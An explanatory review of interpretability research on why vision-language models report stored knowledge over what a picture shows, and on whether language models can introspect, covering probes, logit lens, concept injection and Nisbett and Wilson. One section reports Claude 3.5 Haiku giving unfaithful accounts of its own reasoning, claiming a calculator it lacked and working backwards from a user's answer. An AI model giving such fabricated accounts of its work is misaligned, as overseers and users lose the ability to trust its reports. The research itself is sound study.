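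Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed 493 of the recoloured objects to ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered with the colour in the picture in 58 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, the models might not have encoded the new colour, or they might have encoded it and answered from stored knowledge anyway.

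To measure how strongly a model had encoded the change, the researchers ran it on the blue banana and on the original yellow one, recorded the activations at the same layer, and calculated the distance between the two lists of numbers:

encoding strength = √[(b₁ − y₁)² + (b₂ − y₂)² + …]

Here b₁, b₂, … are the activations for the blue banana, and y₁, y₂, … are those for the yellow one. If a model had missed the change, the two lists would be almost identical and the distance between them would be close to zero.

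The researchers then took the average distance for pictures where the model gave the colour shown and divided it by the average for pictures where it gave the usual colour. If weak encoding caused the errors, this ratio should be well above 1, but it ranged from 0.81 to 1.20. Six of the ten models showed no reliable difference between the two averages. In three of the other four, the encoding was stronger when the model answered wrongly.

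The distance covers every difference between the two pictures, so it does not show that the model encoded blue in particular. The researchers also trained linear probes to read the colour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each model and above 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence was almost the same whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. This is good evidence that the models had usually encoded the blue they failed to report, although some models made few errors to analyse (LLaVA-OneVision made only 22).

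Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the final scores for the two colours. Across seven models, the average gap between these scores correlated with the success rate at 0.847, while encoding strength correlated with it at 0.198. The first correlation is largely to be expected, because the researchers counted an answer as correct when the picture's colour had the higher final score, so a model with a larger average gap will almost inevitably have more correct answers.

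When the researchers replaced all the activations at one layer with those from the yellow-banana run, 60 to 84 per cent of the answers changed from the colour in the picture to the object's usual colour. Replacing only the activations at the image positions had nearly the same effect in most models, so the answer "blue" depends on information at those positions. But this replacement is much like showing the model a yellow banana, so it does not explain why the model sometimes answers "yellow" when the banana in the picture is blue.

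Steering is a better test of that, because it tries to correct the errors. The researchers added the average difference between altered and ordinary pictures to three models' activations, which raised accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. For InternVL2, this worked best at layer 3 and hardly at all at layer 26, where the picture's colour normally overtakes the object's usual colour. This counts slightly against the view that the picture's colour is well encoded early and overridden only later, though a stronger early signal might also be overridden less often.

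### A line that points to the top dot

A model might have more trouble with geometry than with a simple property like colour. In the Watanabe illusion, a short line slopes upwards inside a circle at the lower left, and 11 dots run down the right edge. The line points exactly at the top dot. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people which dot the line would hit if extended. Their average answer was 4.65 from the top, and only six people chose the top dot. Five models also chose dots that were too low, with averages between 4.30 and 8.03.

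The models were probably not repeating a description of this illusion. Four models failed to name it in 80 attempts, although three of them usually recognised the Müller-Lyer drawing and other classic illusions.

Watanabe and colleagues could examine the activations of one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They used 68 similar pictures to train linear probes on its image encoder, and the probe for the target dot was off by 0.71 dots on average. The model's own answers were off by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top and 5.60 when it counted from the bottom, about six and eight times the probe's error.

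The comparison may exaggerate the difference. The probe's error is an average over lines at 17 angles, while the model answered about a single picture whose correct dot is at the end of the column. Picking the middle dot when unsure would give an error of 5. Qwen also gave similar numbers whichever end it counted from, 5.22 from the top and 5.40 from the bottom, although the fifth dot from the top is the seventh from the bottom. A response bias towards the number 5 could explain both answers. The researchers recommend using pictures where the correct dot is in the middle.

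They also examined the language layers with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would choose if it stopped there. When they began the model's reply with "The line would hit the", the correct digit, 1, led around layers 35 to 45, with a peak probability of 0.4 to 0.5. By the last layer, the probability of 1 had fallen to 0.04 and that of 5 had risen to 0.29. When the reply began "The topmost dot is the", 1 stayed ahead and finished at 0.94.

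Watanabe and colleagues conclude that late layers overwrite a correct answer when the model has to make a visual judgement. But the correct digit was 1 in every trial, and the topmost dot is number 1 whichever way the line points, so the digit might have led in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the line. Repeating the test with a line that points to the eighth dot would help settle this.

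The researchers also tried naming the illusion or telling Qwen to ignore prior knowledge, but its answers barely changed, whereas a similar instruction had a large effect on GPT-5 in VI-Probe. Qwen's average came close to 1 only when they told it the correct answer.

### Legs that the probes could count

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar late shift using a set of pictures whose correct answers varied. They took 197 pairs from Vo and colleagues' collection of familiar animals and objects, each pair showing an ordinary version and an altered one, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct number for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones.

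At each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, to read the number from the last position of the question. Such probes can find more complicated patterns than linear ones. When the model wrongly gave the usual number, a probe at some middle layer had assigned the true number a probability above 50 per cent in 49.8 per cent of errors for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 62.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter one. In later layers, the probes favoured the usual number. In the remaining errors, the model may not have encoded the extra leg, or the probes may have missed it.

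Zhou and colleagues then tested when the number begins to influence the answer. They ran the smaller model on an ordinary picture and replaced the activations at the last position, one layer at a time, with those from the altered picture. They measured how much this raised the score of the altered number relative to the usual one. Replacing the activations at the final layer transfers the whole effect, which averaged 0.301. The effect was 0.067 (22 per cent of the total) just before layer 27 and 0.223 (74 per cent) just after it. Attention in that layer accounted for nearly all of the increase. The probes could therefore detect the number well before it had much influence on the answer.

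Errors of this kind also occur with ordinary photographs. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. They estimate that the models had encoded the necessary information in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. Since a probe can guess correctly or miss something, they also calculated a lower bound:

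lower bound = 1 − (share of errors where the probe finds nothing) ÷ (the same share after obscuring the object)

Suppose the probe finds nothing in 20 per cent of the errors, and in 80 per cent of cases after the researchers blur or partly cover the object. The model then encoded the information in at least 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 75 per cent, of the errors. The actual lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. They rest on the assumption that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the model did not encode the information as when the object is obscured.

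Directing more of the models' attention to the object was twice as likely to correct an error when the probe had found the information as when it had not. The probe must therefore have detected something relevant to the answer.

### Red strawberries called blue

The opposite failure occurs when a model sees a picture of a blue strawberry and, asked what color strawberries usually are, answers blue. The answer is wrong because the question was about stored knowledge, but it doesn't count as an override here because it agrees with the percept.

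The table gives Lietzow and colleagues' results for each of their five models. The last two columns show how many answers changed to the competing colour when the researchers switched off the attention heads that promote the answer the question calls for.

| Model | Right about the usual colour, ordinary picture | Right about the usual colour, recoloured picture | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
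|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

The models could have read the colour red from an ordinary picture of a strawberry, so the high scores in the first column do not prove that they used stored knowledge. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, avoided this problem by first testing models without a picture. Given only the words "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a 78 per cent probability of coming next. When they added a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17 per cent and "sun" rose to 26. Across 436 such sentences, the model favoured the common-sense continuation only 27 per cent of the time when it had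 the picture.

A few of the critical heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified are late heads that write a colour directly into the running total that becomes the answer. Most of the others write no colour but affect which information reaches the answer. Switching off feed-forward blocks, where facts about strawberries are probably stored, usually had a smaller effect. A model can therefore have the right fact in its weights without using it in its answer.

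The researchers repeated the procedure on other odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, to see whether the heads deal only with colour. They found mostly the same heads, including all 12 promoting heads in PaliGemma 10B. Switching these heads off changed between 38.1 and 59.3 per cent of the knowledge answers and between 3.7 and 14.3 per cent of the picture answers. Each model had only 17 to 33 suitable scenes, and for LLaVA-NeXT the difference could have been due to chance.

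In their main experiment, Lietzow and colleagues also analysed only the pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, which was fewer than a fifth of all the pictures for Qwen-VL 3B. Because they compared two questions about the same picture, the heads may respond partly to the word "usually" and not only to the conflict. The researchers suggest varying the question and the picture together to separate these effects.

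In the leg-counting errors, the usual answer scored highest in the last layers, but this does not always happen. When Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-NeXT and asked about the colour of "most" strawberries, the usual colour's score rose in the middle to late layers, but the score for the colour in the picture then overtook it.

### What decides which answer wins

The wording of the question greatly affects the answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues showed three models pictures of recoloured objects and asked questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The models were right 82 to 84 per cent of the time on the first kind of question and 38 to 47 per cent on the second. Changing "this" to "most" clearly affected their answers, but those answers often still followed the picture.

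The property being asked about can matter even more. Qwen2.5-VL-3B named the altered colour correctly in at least 86 per cent of the pictures used by Lietzow and colleagues, but gave the correct number for only 6 of Zhou and colleagues' 197 altered pictures, although both questions were about what the picture showed. A new colour covers the whole strawberry, whereas an extra leg covers only a few of the squares the encoder processes, and the model also has to count. So there is probably no general rule for whether this model answers from the picture or from memory.

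Answers about size are harder to interpret. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", the models' answers agreed with their earlier ones only about half the time. The models may have been reacting to words in the question without comparing the objects.

Models also make better use of visual details that have names. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the same part of an object in two pictures. Some parts, such as a bicycle pedal, had ordinary names, and others, such as the joint between two tubes, did not. Qwen3-VL-8B was right up to 65.3 per cent of the time for named parts and 47.9 per cent for unnamed ones. Comparing its activations directly would have given 68.6 and 61.6 per cent, so the model left much more information unused when a part had no name. Teaching models made-up names for new shapes improved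 their answers. Names do not explain why Qwen reports colours better than leg counts, however, because "three" is as easy to say as "blue".

Larger models may be better at using whichever source the question calls for, the picture or memory, rather than leaning more towards one of them overall. On questions about the colour shown, InternVL2 followed the picture 58 per cent of the time with 8 billion parameters and 87 per cent with 26 billion. On questions about the usual colour, the larger Qwen and PaliGemma models were better at ignoring the picture. LLaVA-v1.5 is an exception, as it followed the picture 91 per cent of the time at both sizes tested. It is also uncertain whether the pattern continues in the leading commercial models, because outside researchers cannot examine their activations.

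### What a successful probe proves

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models "already see" and have trouble acting on it. Their probes show that information about the colour was present, but not that the model perceived the banana as blue. Nobody would say an image file perceives blue, yet a simple classifier could use the numbers in the file to tell a blue banana from a yellow one.

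A probe can also compute an answer that the model has not computed. The dot probe for the Watanabe illusion learned from pictures labelled with the correct dot. If the encoder represents the line's position and slope, the probe may have learned to extend the line. Its success shows that the encoder supplies enough information to find the correct dot, but the model itself may never have identified it.

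*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a related gap in tasks where models had to choose a set of items that met several conditions. With eight items, probes could partly detect whether a given item belonged to the set (0.685 to 0.729, where 0.5 is chance), but they could barely predict whether the model's whole answer would be correct (0.521 to 0.611). Detecting parts of a solution inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model has combined them.

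Researchers can check a probe by training it on random labels, a control that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes for language models. If the probe learns arbitrary labels for words as easily as real ones, its success may come from memorising the words. Passing this control makes it more likely that the probe has found a real feature, but not that the model uses the feature.

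*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) cites experiments where removing a readable feature had no effect on a model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could read little from them, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model ignores something.

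Comparing a probe's success rate with the number of answers that change can also mislead. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about. On 83 pictures, probes on the image encoders of six models detected the blur with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, but only 2 to 11 per cent of the models' answers changed. Zhang had chosen these pictures because blurring them barely affected the output of one of the six models, so that model's answers, at least, were unlikely to change. An answer can also stay the same because it is still correct, as when a model encodes the blur on a dog and answers that the picture shows a dog.

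Zhou and colleagues used a stronger test, increasing the blur in seven steps until no outlines remained. Between 28.7 and 48.1 per cent of answers stayed the same at every step, depending on the model. Those answers probably did not depend on much visual detail.

A model can also use the right information and still give the wrong answer because of a response bias. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small text model that answered "yes" to every question about whether something was valid, so it was right exactly half the time. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was still usually larger for valid items than for invalid ones, and ranking the items by that gap gave a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is again chance. In signal detection terms, the model could distinguish the items fairly well, but its criterion was so low that it always said "yes". The output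 scores were enough to show this without a probe.

Even information that a model encodes and uses may not be its percept. People say the Moon looks larger at the horizon than overhead, although its image on the retina is almost the same size in both positions. A researcher who could measure only that image might conclude that viewers perceive two equal Moons and misreport them. Murray and colleagues' results suggest why this would be a mistake, since visual processing can change how large something looks after light reaches the eye.

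An accurate probe on a model's image encoder might be like a measurement of the retina. If the encoder's output counts as the percept, Qwen's answers about the Watanabe illusion look unfaithful to it. If some of the language layers are still part of visual processing, they might produce an illusion, which the model could then report faithfully. Nobody knows at which layer the reasoning starts, even in a model with a separate encoder.

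The blue banana is a clearer case. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the difference between the altered and ordinary pictures kept growing up to the final layer, and nothing suggests that visual processing had turned the banana yellow. The answer "yellow" is therefore probably an override, however one defines the term.

For the illusion, researchers could look for a layer where the encoded direction of the line is wrong in the same way as the answer. They could then correct the direction at that layer and see whether the model chooses a higher dot.

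## Reporting how one works, and where such reports come from

People who say that the Moon looks bigger tonight are describing an appearance. If they add that it looks bigger because it is next to the rooftops, they are making a causal claim that they can't establish just by looking. Kaufman and Rock found that the terrain mattered by blocking the view of it, not by asking viewers to explain what they saw. Similarly, if a model calls a blue banana yellow and then explains why it gave that answer, the explanation needs separate evidence.

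The best-known doubts about such explanations come from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They thought it would be absurd to ask people how much they had relied on converging lines to judge depth, because people are almost unaware of how their perception works. But people answer fluently when asked why they like someone or chose something, and Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where these answers come from.

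### Four identical pairs of stockings

In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop. They asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, then asked each person why they chose it. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman". The researchers found the effect by accident, after trying to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments. They suggest that shoppers may habitually look at everything before choosing, which would favour whatever they see last.

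Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have suspected that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking silly. Also, because the experiment shows the effect only across many people, it cannot identify which shoppers would have picked a different pair in a different order. Some who denied the effect may therefore have been right about themselves.

Another of their experiments estimated how many people had been influenced. Students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. The idea was that the pair would make them more likely to say "Tide". Over eight such pairs, memorising them raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students hardly ever gave the word pairs as a reason, and said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about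 the pairs, about a third said that they had probably had an effect. The researchers compared these answers with the estimated number of people who had really been influenced:

awareness ratio = people who report an influence ÷ (expected answers with the pair − expected answers without it)

Suppose 20 out of 100 students say "Tide" after learning the pair, and 10 out of 100 say it without learning the pair. The pair has then influenced about 10 students. If 15 report an influence, the ratio of reported to actual influences is 150 per cent, and at least some of those students must be wrong. In the experiment, this ratio ranged from 0 to 244 per cent for different words, so people missed some real influences and reported others that had probably not occurred.

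### Theories about why anyone would do that

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories mostly learned from their culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people may simply have asked themselves why people enjoy parties. The only private information they need for that explanation is whether their worst enemies were there.

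If this is right, people who were never in the situation should give similar explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long job application from a woman applying to be a crisis-centre counsellor. They varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants read the application, rated the woman in four ways, and said how each fact had influenced their ratings. Observers who had not read the application guessed how such facts would influence the ratings.

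The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but observers could also guess these influences, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Most people have a reasonable theory of what makes someone seem intelligent but a worse one of what makes someone likeable, and the readers and observers were wrong about likeability in similar ways. Each correlation seems to be based on only five facts, so the exact values matter less than the contrast between the columns.

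Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's explanation demonstrates awareness only if it is more accurate than that of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

### What people can report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that people can report what they are attending to but guess when asked about things they never attended to. A shopper who noticed how sheer the stockings were can say so. To know that the stockings' position made a difference, the shopper would have to compare this choice with the one they would have made from a different arrangement, and nobody had made that comparison.

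Ericsson and Simon also blame delays between the event and the question. Delay explains little about the stockings, because the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as people had announced their choice. It is more relevant to the word pairs. Earlier researchers had found that people used previously learned words to remember new pairs but seemed unaware of doing so. When Dean and Martin showed people each item again and asked exactly what came to mind, most mentioned at least one of the linking words.

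People's reports during a task can be very accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated the rule they were following before they placed each card, and their placement matched that rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The detail in a report also matters. Someone who has just solved a problem could say that they broke it into smaller goals without remembering anything about how they solved it. If they immediately name particular goals that fit the solution, their answer is harder to explain unless they remember those steps.

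The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they currently sense and what they plan. A description of how the Moon looks is a report of this kind, although inference can still affect the words people choose. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that the stockings experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, while introspection would be directed at the process of deciding. That may successfully defend introspection, but "Why did you choose that pair?" is still a question about causes, and people often want a causal explanation from a model too.

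### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined whether the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku writes down are the ones it actually took. They identified *features*, which are patterns in the model's activations that respond to something recognisable, and traced how these features affected each other and the answer.

When researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, they found that it used two routes at once. One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other route worked out only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

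When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right result, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They also traced the addition within this longer conversation and found the same two routes.

The features affect the answers. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume in a list of references. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. Their method captures only part of what a model computes, so they could have missed some carrying, but the routes they found are enough to produce 95.

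A person who knew nothing about the inside of the model would probably have given the same explanation as the model did. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the explanation is therefore no evidence that the model was aware of its method. According to the researchers, the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training rewarded whatever internal method produced correct sums, while the model learned its explanations by imitating people's, so the explanations need not match the method.

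A model's written steps sometimes match its processing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the tracing suggested that it worked from the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. In another version, the user said that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. It worked backwards from the user's answer even though it wrote out its steps before giving its own.

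### What models learn to say about themselves

A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own states, dispositions or processing. It may come from a *self-belief*, which is something, true or false, that the model has learned to say or assume about itself. "I carried the 1" probably came from a self-belief.

Many of a model's beliefs about itself come from human writing about thinking. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model described brainstorming, picturing elephants on the savanna, and revising the poem after reading it aloud several times, though it had no way of reading anything aloud. Some of the other steps might correspond loosely to something in the model, since features related to elephants must have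 been active, but Comșa and Shanahan think the whole description most likely imitates what human writers say.

The human descriptions may not be accurate either. If shoppers invent plausible reasons for choosing stockings, a model that learns from what shoppers write will learn to give those reasons too.

Text about AI is another source of such reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, it usually answered that it didn't have one. It attributed the setting to "traditional language models", although it was itself a language model with a sampling temperature. Some answers confused the setting with body temperature. The model had evidently learned facts about language models but did not reliably apply them to itself.

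Developers also train models in how to describe themselves. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may call itself a transformer-based language model because it has learned to say so. This training can also affect whether a model is willing to answer. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A model's claim that it cannot observe its own states may therefore be a response bias, and a vivid description of its inner life may be an imitation.

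Ordinary training does little to correct mistaken self-beliefs. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) argues that models do not observe their internal states during training, so they can learn about them only indirectly. Some models, for example, divide some of their layers into many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. One can ask such a model which expert its seventeenth layer ranked highest for the word "cat". Human writing does not contain the answer, and a random guess among 256 experts would be right once in 256 attempts. Geiping trained models on questions like this, checking their answers against their actual internal states, and found that they learned quickly. A model can therefore acquire some ability to report its states, but it may need training that checks its reports against them.

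### A causal link

Researchers disagree about when a self-report should count as introspection. Philosophers have traditionally described introspection as a direct and privileged way of knowing one's own mind. Comșa and Shanahan use a weaker definition that doesn't require such access: a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. A model's description of how it wrote a poem about elephants doesn't meet this definition, because the description probably did not come from the process that produced the poem.

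Their example of a success is a report about temperature. Before a model turns its scores into probabilities, it divides them by the temperature T:

probability of a token ∝ e^(score ÷ T)

A token whose score is 1 higher than another's is e^(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4, times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 1.9 times as likely at 1.5. Unlikely words therefore appear more often at high temperatures. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and use it to judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature therefore affected the answer through the sentence.

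Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you are asleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You can correctly say whether you have a fever, and your body caused the reading, but you have not introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

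Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with four newer models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, and varied the kind of sentence. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after writing a "factual" one, whatever the real temperature. The models were then asked to judge sentences by other models. No model judged its own temperature better than another model could, and overall the models did no better than chance. The misleading instructions probably made the task harder than the original. But they affected every model, and a model that could sense its own temperature should still have had an advantage.

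Song and colleagues propose that, to count as introspection, a process must give a model more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. This resembles the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set for people, but adds a limit on the observer's effort. Without that limit, an outsider who could inspect every activation might always match the model.

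### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey sets out four criteria for a self-report. They are easiest to understand through *concept injection*, in which researchers steer a model with the pattern for a chosen concept to test whether it detects this.

The first criterion is that the description must be accurate. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 fails, as far as the tracing can show, while Gemini's answer of "low" at a temperature of 0.5 passes.

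A model's description of its state is grounded only if a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it has learned to say so is accurate, but its description isn't grounded. A model meets the requirement if it mentions the ocean when researchers add the pattern for "ocean", and bread when they add the pattern for "bread".

Internality rules out self-reports that a model could work out from what it has already written. Gemini's judgement of its temperature fails for this reason. A model also fails if researchers add a concept that makes it talk constantly about one subject, and it reports this only after writing a few sentences. It would pass if it identified the concept before writing anything related to it.

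The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register its own state before reporting it. Suppose researchers add the pattern for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and the added pattern then makes "love" the most likely next word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model may not have recognised anything about its own state.

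Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought. The pattern for "love" makes the word "love" more likely but has no obvious connection with "yes", so a correct "yes" seems to require an extra step. The model would pass if, in that step, it represented the thought as one it was having. Lindsey did not identify such a representation directly, and the evidence for it comes from correct answers, which Claude Opus 4.1 gave about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions.

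### Privileged access and second-order computation

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One, *privileged access*, requires a self-report to depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. Because each word a model writes becomes part of its input, this condition covers much of what Lindsey means by internality.

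An experiment by Ji-An and colleagues fails this condition. They gave a model short descriptions of everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, and used a probe on the model's activations to sort the descriptions into two groups. Then they showed the model some examples with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did well, but this doesn't show that it could tell what its activations were like, because the probe had learned to detect wrongdoing and the model could have succeeded just by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels instead, so that the groups no longer reflected whether an action was wrong. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. Concept injection meets the condition by design, because nothing in the input reveals which concept the researchers have added.

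*Second-order computation* means that the model produces its report from a representation of another of its representations. A model that decides whether a film review is positive fails, because it uses its internal states to reach an answer about the review. Singh and colleagues also describe a simple alarm that measures the overall size of the activations:

size = √(a₁² + a₂² + …)

A model could have an alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its activations exceeds a fixed limit. The alarm could be very reliable, and it would have privileged access because it responds to something that is not in the input. But it would only compare a number with a limit, without representing the activations as states of the system.

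Singh and colleagues give a *reflective* program as an example that passes. Like an ordinary program, it uses the values in its memory, but it can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They know of no sufficient evidence that a language model does something similar. Accurate answers would not be enough to show this, because the alarm could give the same ones. Researchers would also need to examine how the model produces its answers.

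The alarm is also a problem for Lindsey's question about unexpected thoughts, because it could trigger a "yes" whenever someone had added a strong pattern. The pattern itself could then supply the name of the concept, as in the "love" example, and the model would give a convincing report without the recognition that Lindsey is looking for.

How much this matters depends on what the report is for. Someone who only wants to know whether a model has been tampered with could rely on a good alarm, as one can rely on Armstrong's thermometer. But an alarm that detects tampering gives no reason to believe the same model's explanation of why it chose an answer.

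### Working out one's own mind

Some philosophers doubt that even people have the inner monitor that the strong definition describes. On Peter Carruthers' view, as Singh and colleagues summarise it, people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If so, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have been explaining their choices in the normal way, but with a poor theory of what affects a choice. Gemini's guess about its temperature would also be closer to human self-knowledge than the comparison with a thermometer suggests.

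Alex Byrne has a different explanation of how people can know what they believe without looking inward. To find out whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining. A model could do the same when someone asks whether it believes that strawberries are red. It would think about strawberries, answer "yes", and usually be right about its belief, without representing any of its own activations. This method would not have helped Claude explain its addition, because thinking about 36 and 59 reveals their sum but not how the model added them.

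## Whether a model can report a state planted in it

Anthropic's researchers could tell that Claude had misdescribed how it added 36 and 59 only because they had traced the calculation themselves. Nobody has traced the computation behind most self-reports, so there is nothing to check them against. Concept injection solves this problem by having researchers put a state of their own choosing into the model before they ask about it.

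### Planting a thought

Suppose the chosen concept is bread. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to reply. Doing the same with many other words gave an average, and subtracting this average left a pattern specific to bread:

bread pattern = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

The model then reads a prompt which explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The prompt ends by asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While the model processes this question and writes its answer, the researcher adds the pattern at the same layer:

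new activations = old activations + strength × bread pattern

On control trials, the researcher injects nothing but uses the same prompt. The right answer is "yes, bread" after an injection and "no" on a control trial.

### What Claude answered

Lindsey tried 50 randomly chosen words on several Claude models. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning the concept. The last requirement applies Lindsey's internality criterion, which excludes reports that a model could infer from its own writing.

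Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials, the released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought. A run of 100 trials without a false alarm would be unlikely if the true false-alarm rate were above 3 per cent.

Whether Claude reported an injected concept depended heavily on the strength of the injection. When it was weak, Claude usually answered that it detected nothing. When it was very strong, Claude wrote about the concept instead of answering the question. After an injection of "poetry", for example, it wrote "I find poetry as a living breath". Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, although Claude still missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others. In one trial with "ocean", it answered that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

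Success also depended on the injection layer and peaked about two thirds of the way through the model. With injections in later layers, Claude sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting a thought, or reported one only after writing the word.

The patterns might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by adding them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also have said "yes" only because that was the easiest way to bring up the word "bread". Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1, in another version of the prompt, that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

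Only the "yes" and the name of the concept can be checked this way. Claude also described some thoughts as overly intense or standing out unnaturally, but it may have made up these details. The results also depend on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and only asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that Claude had detected the concept.

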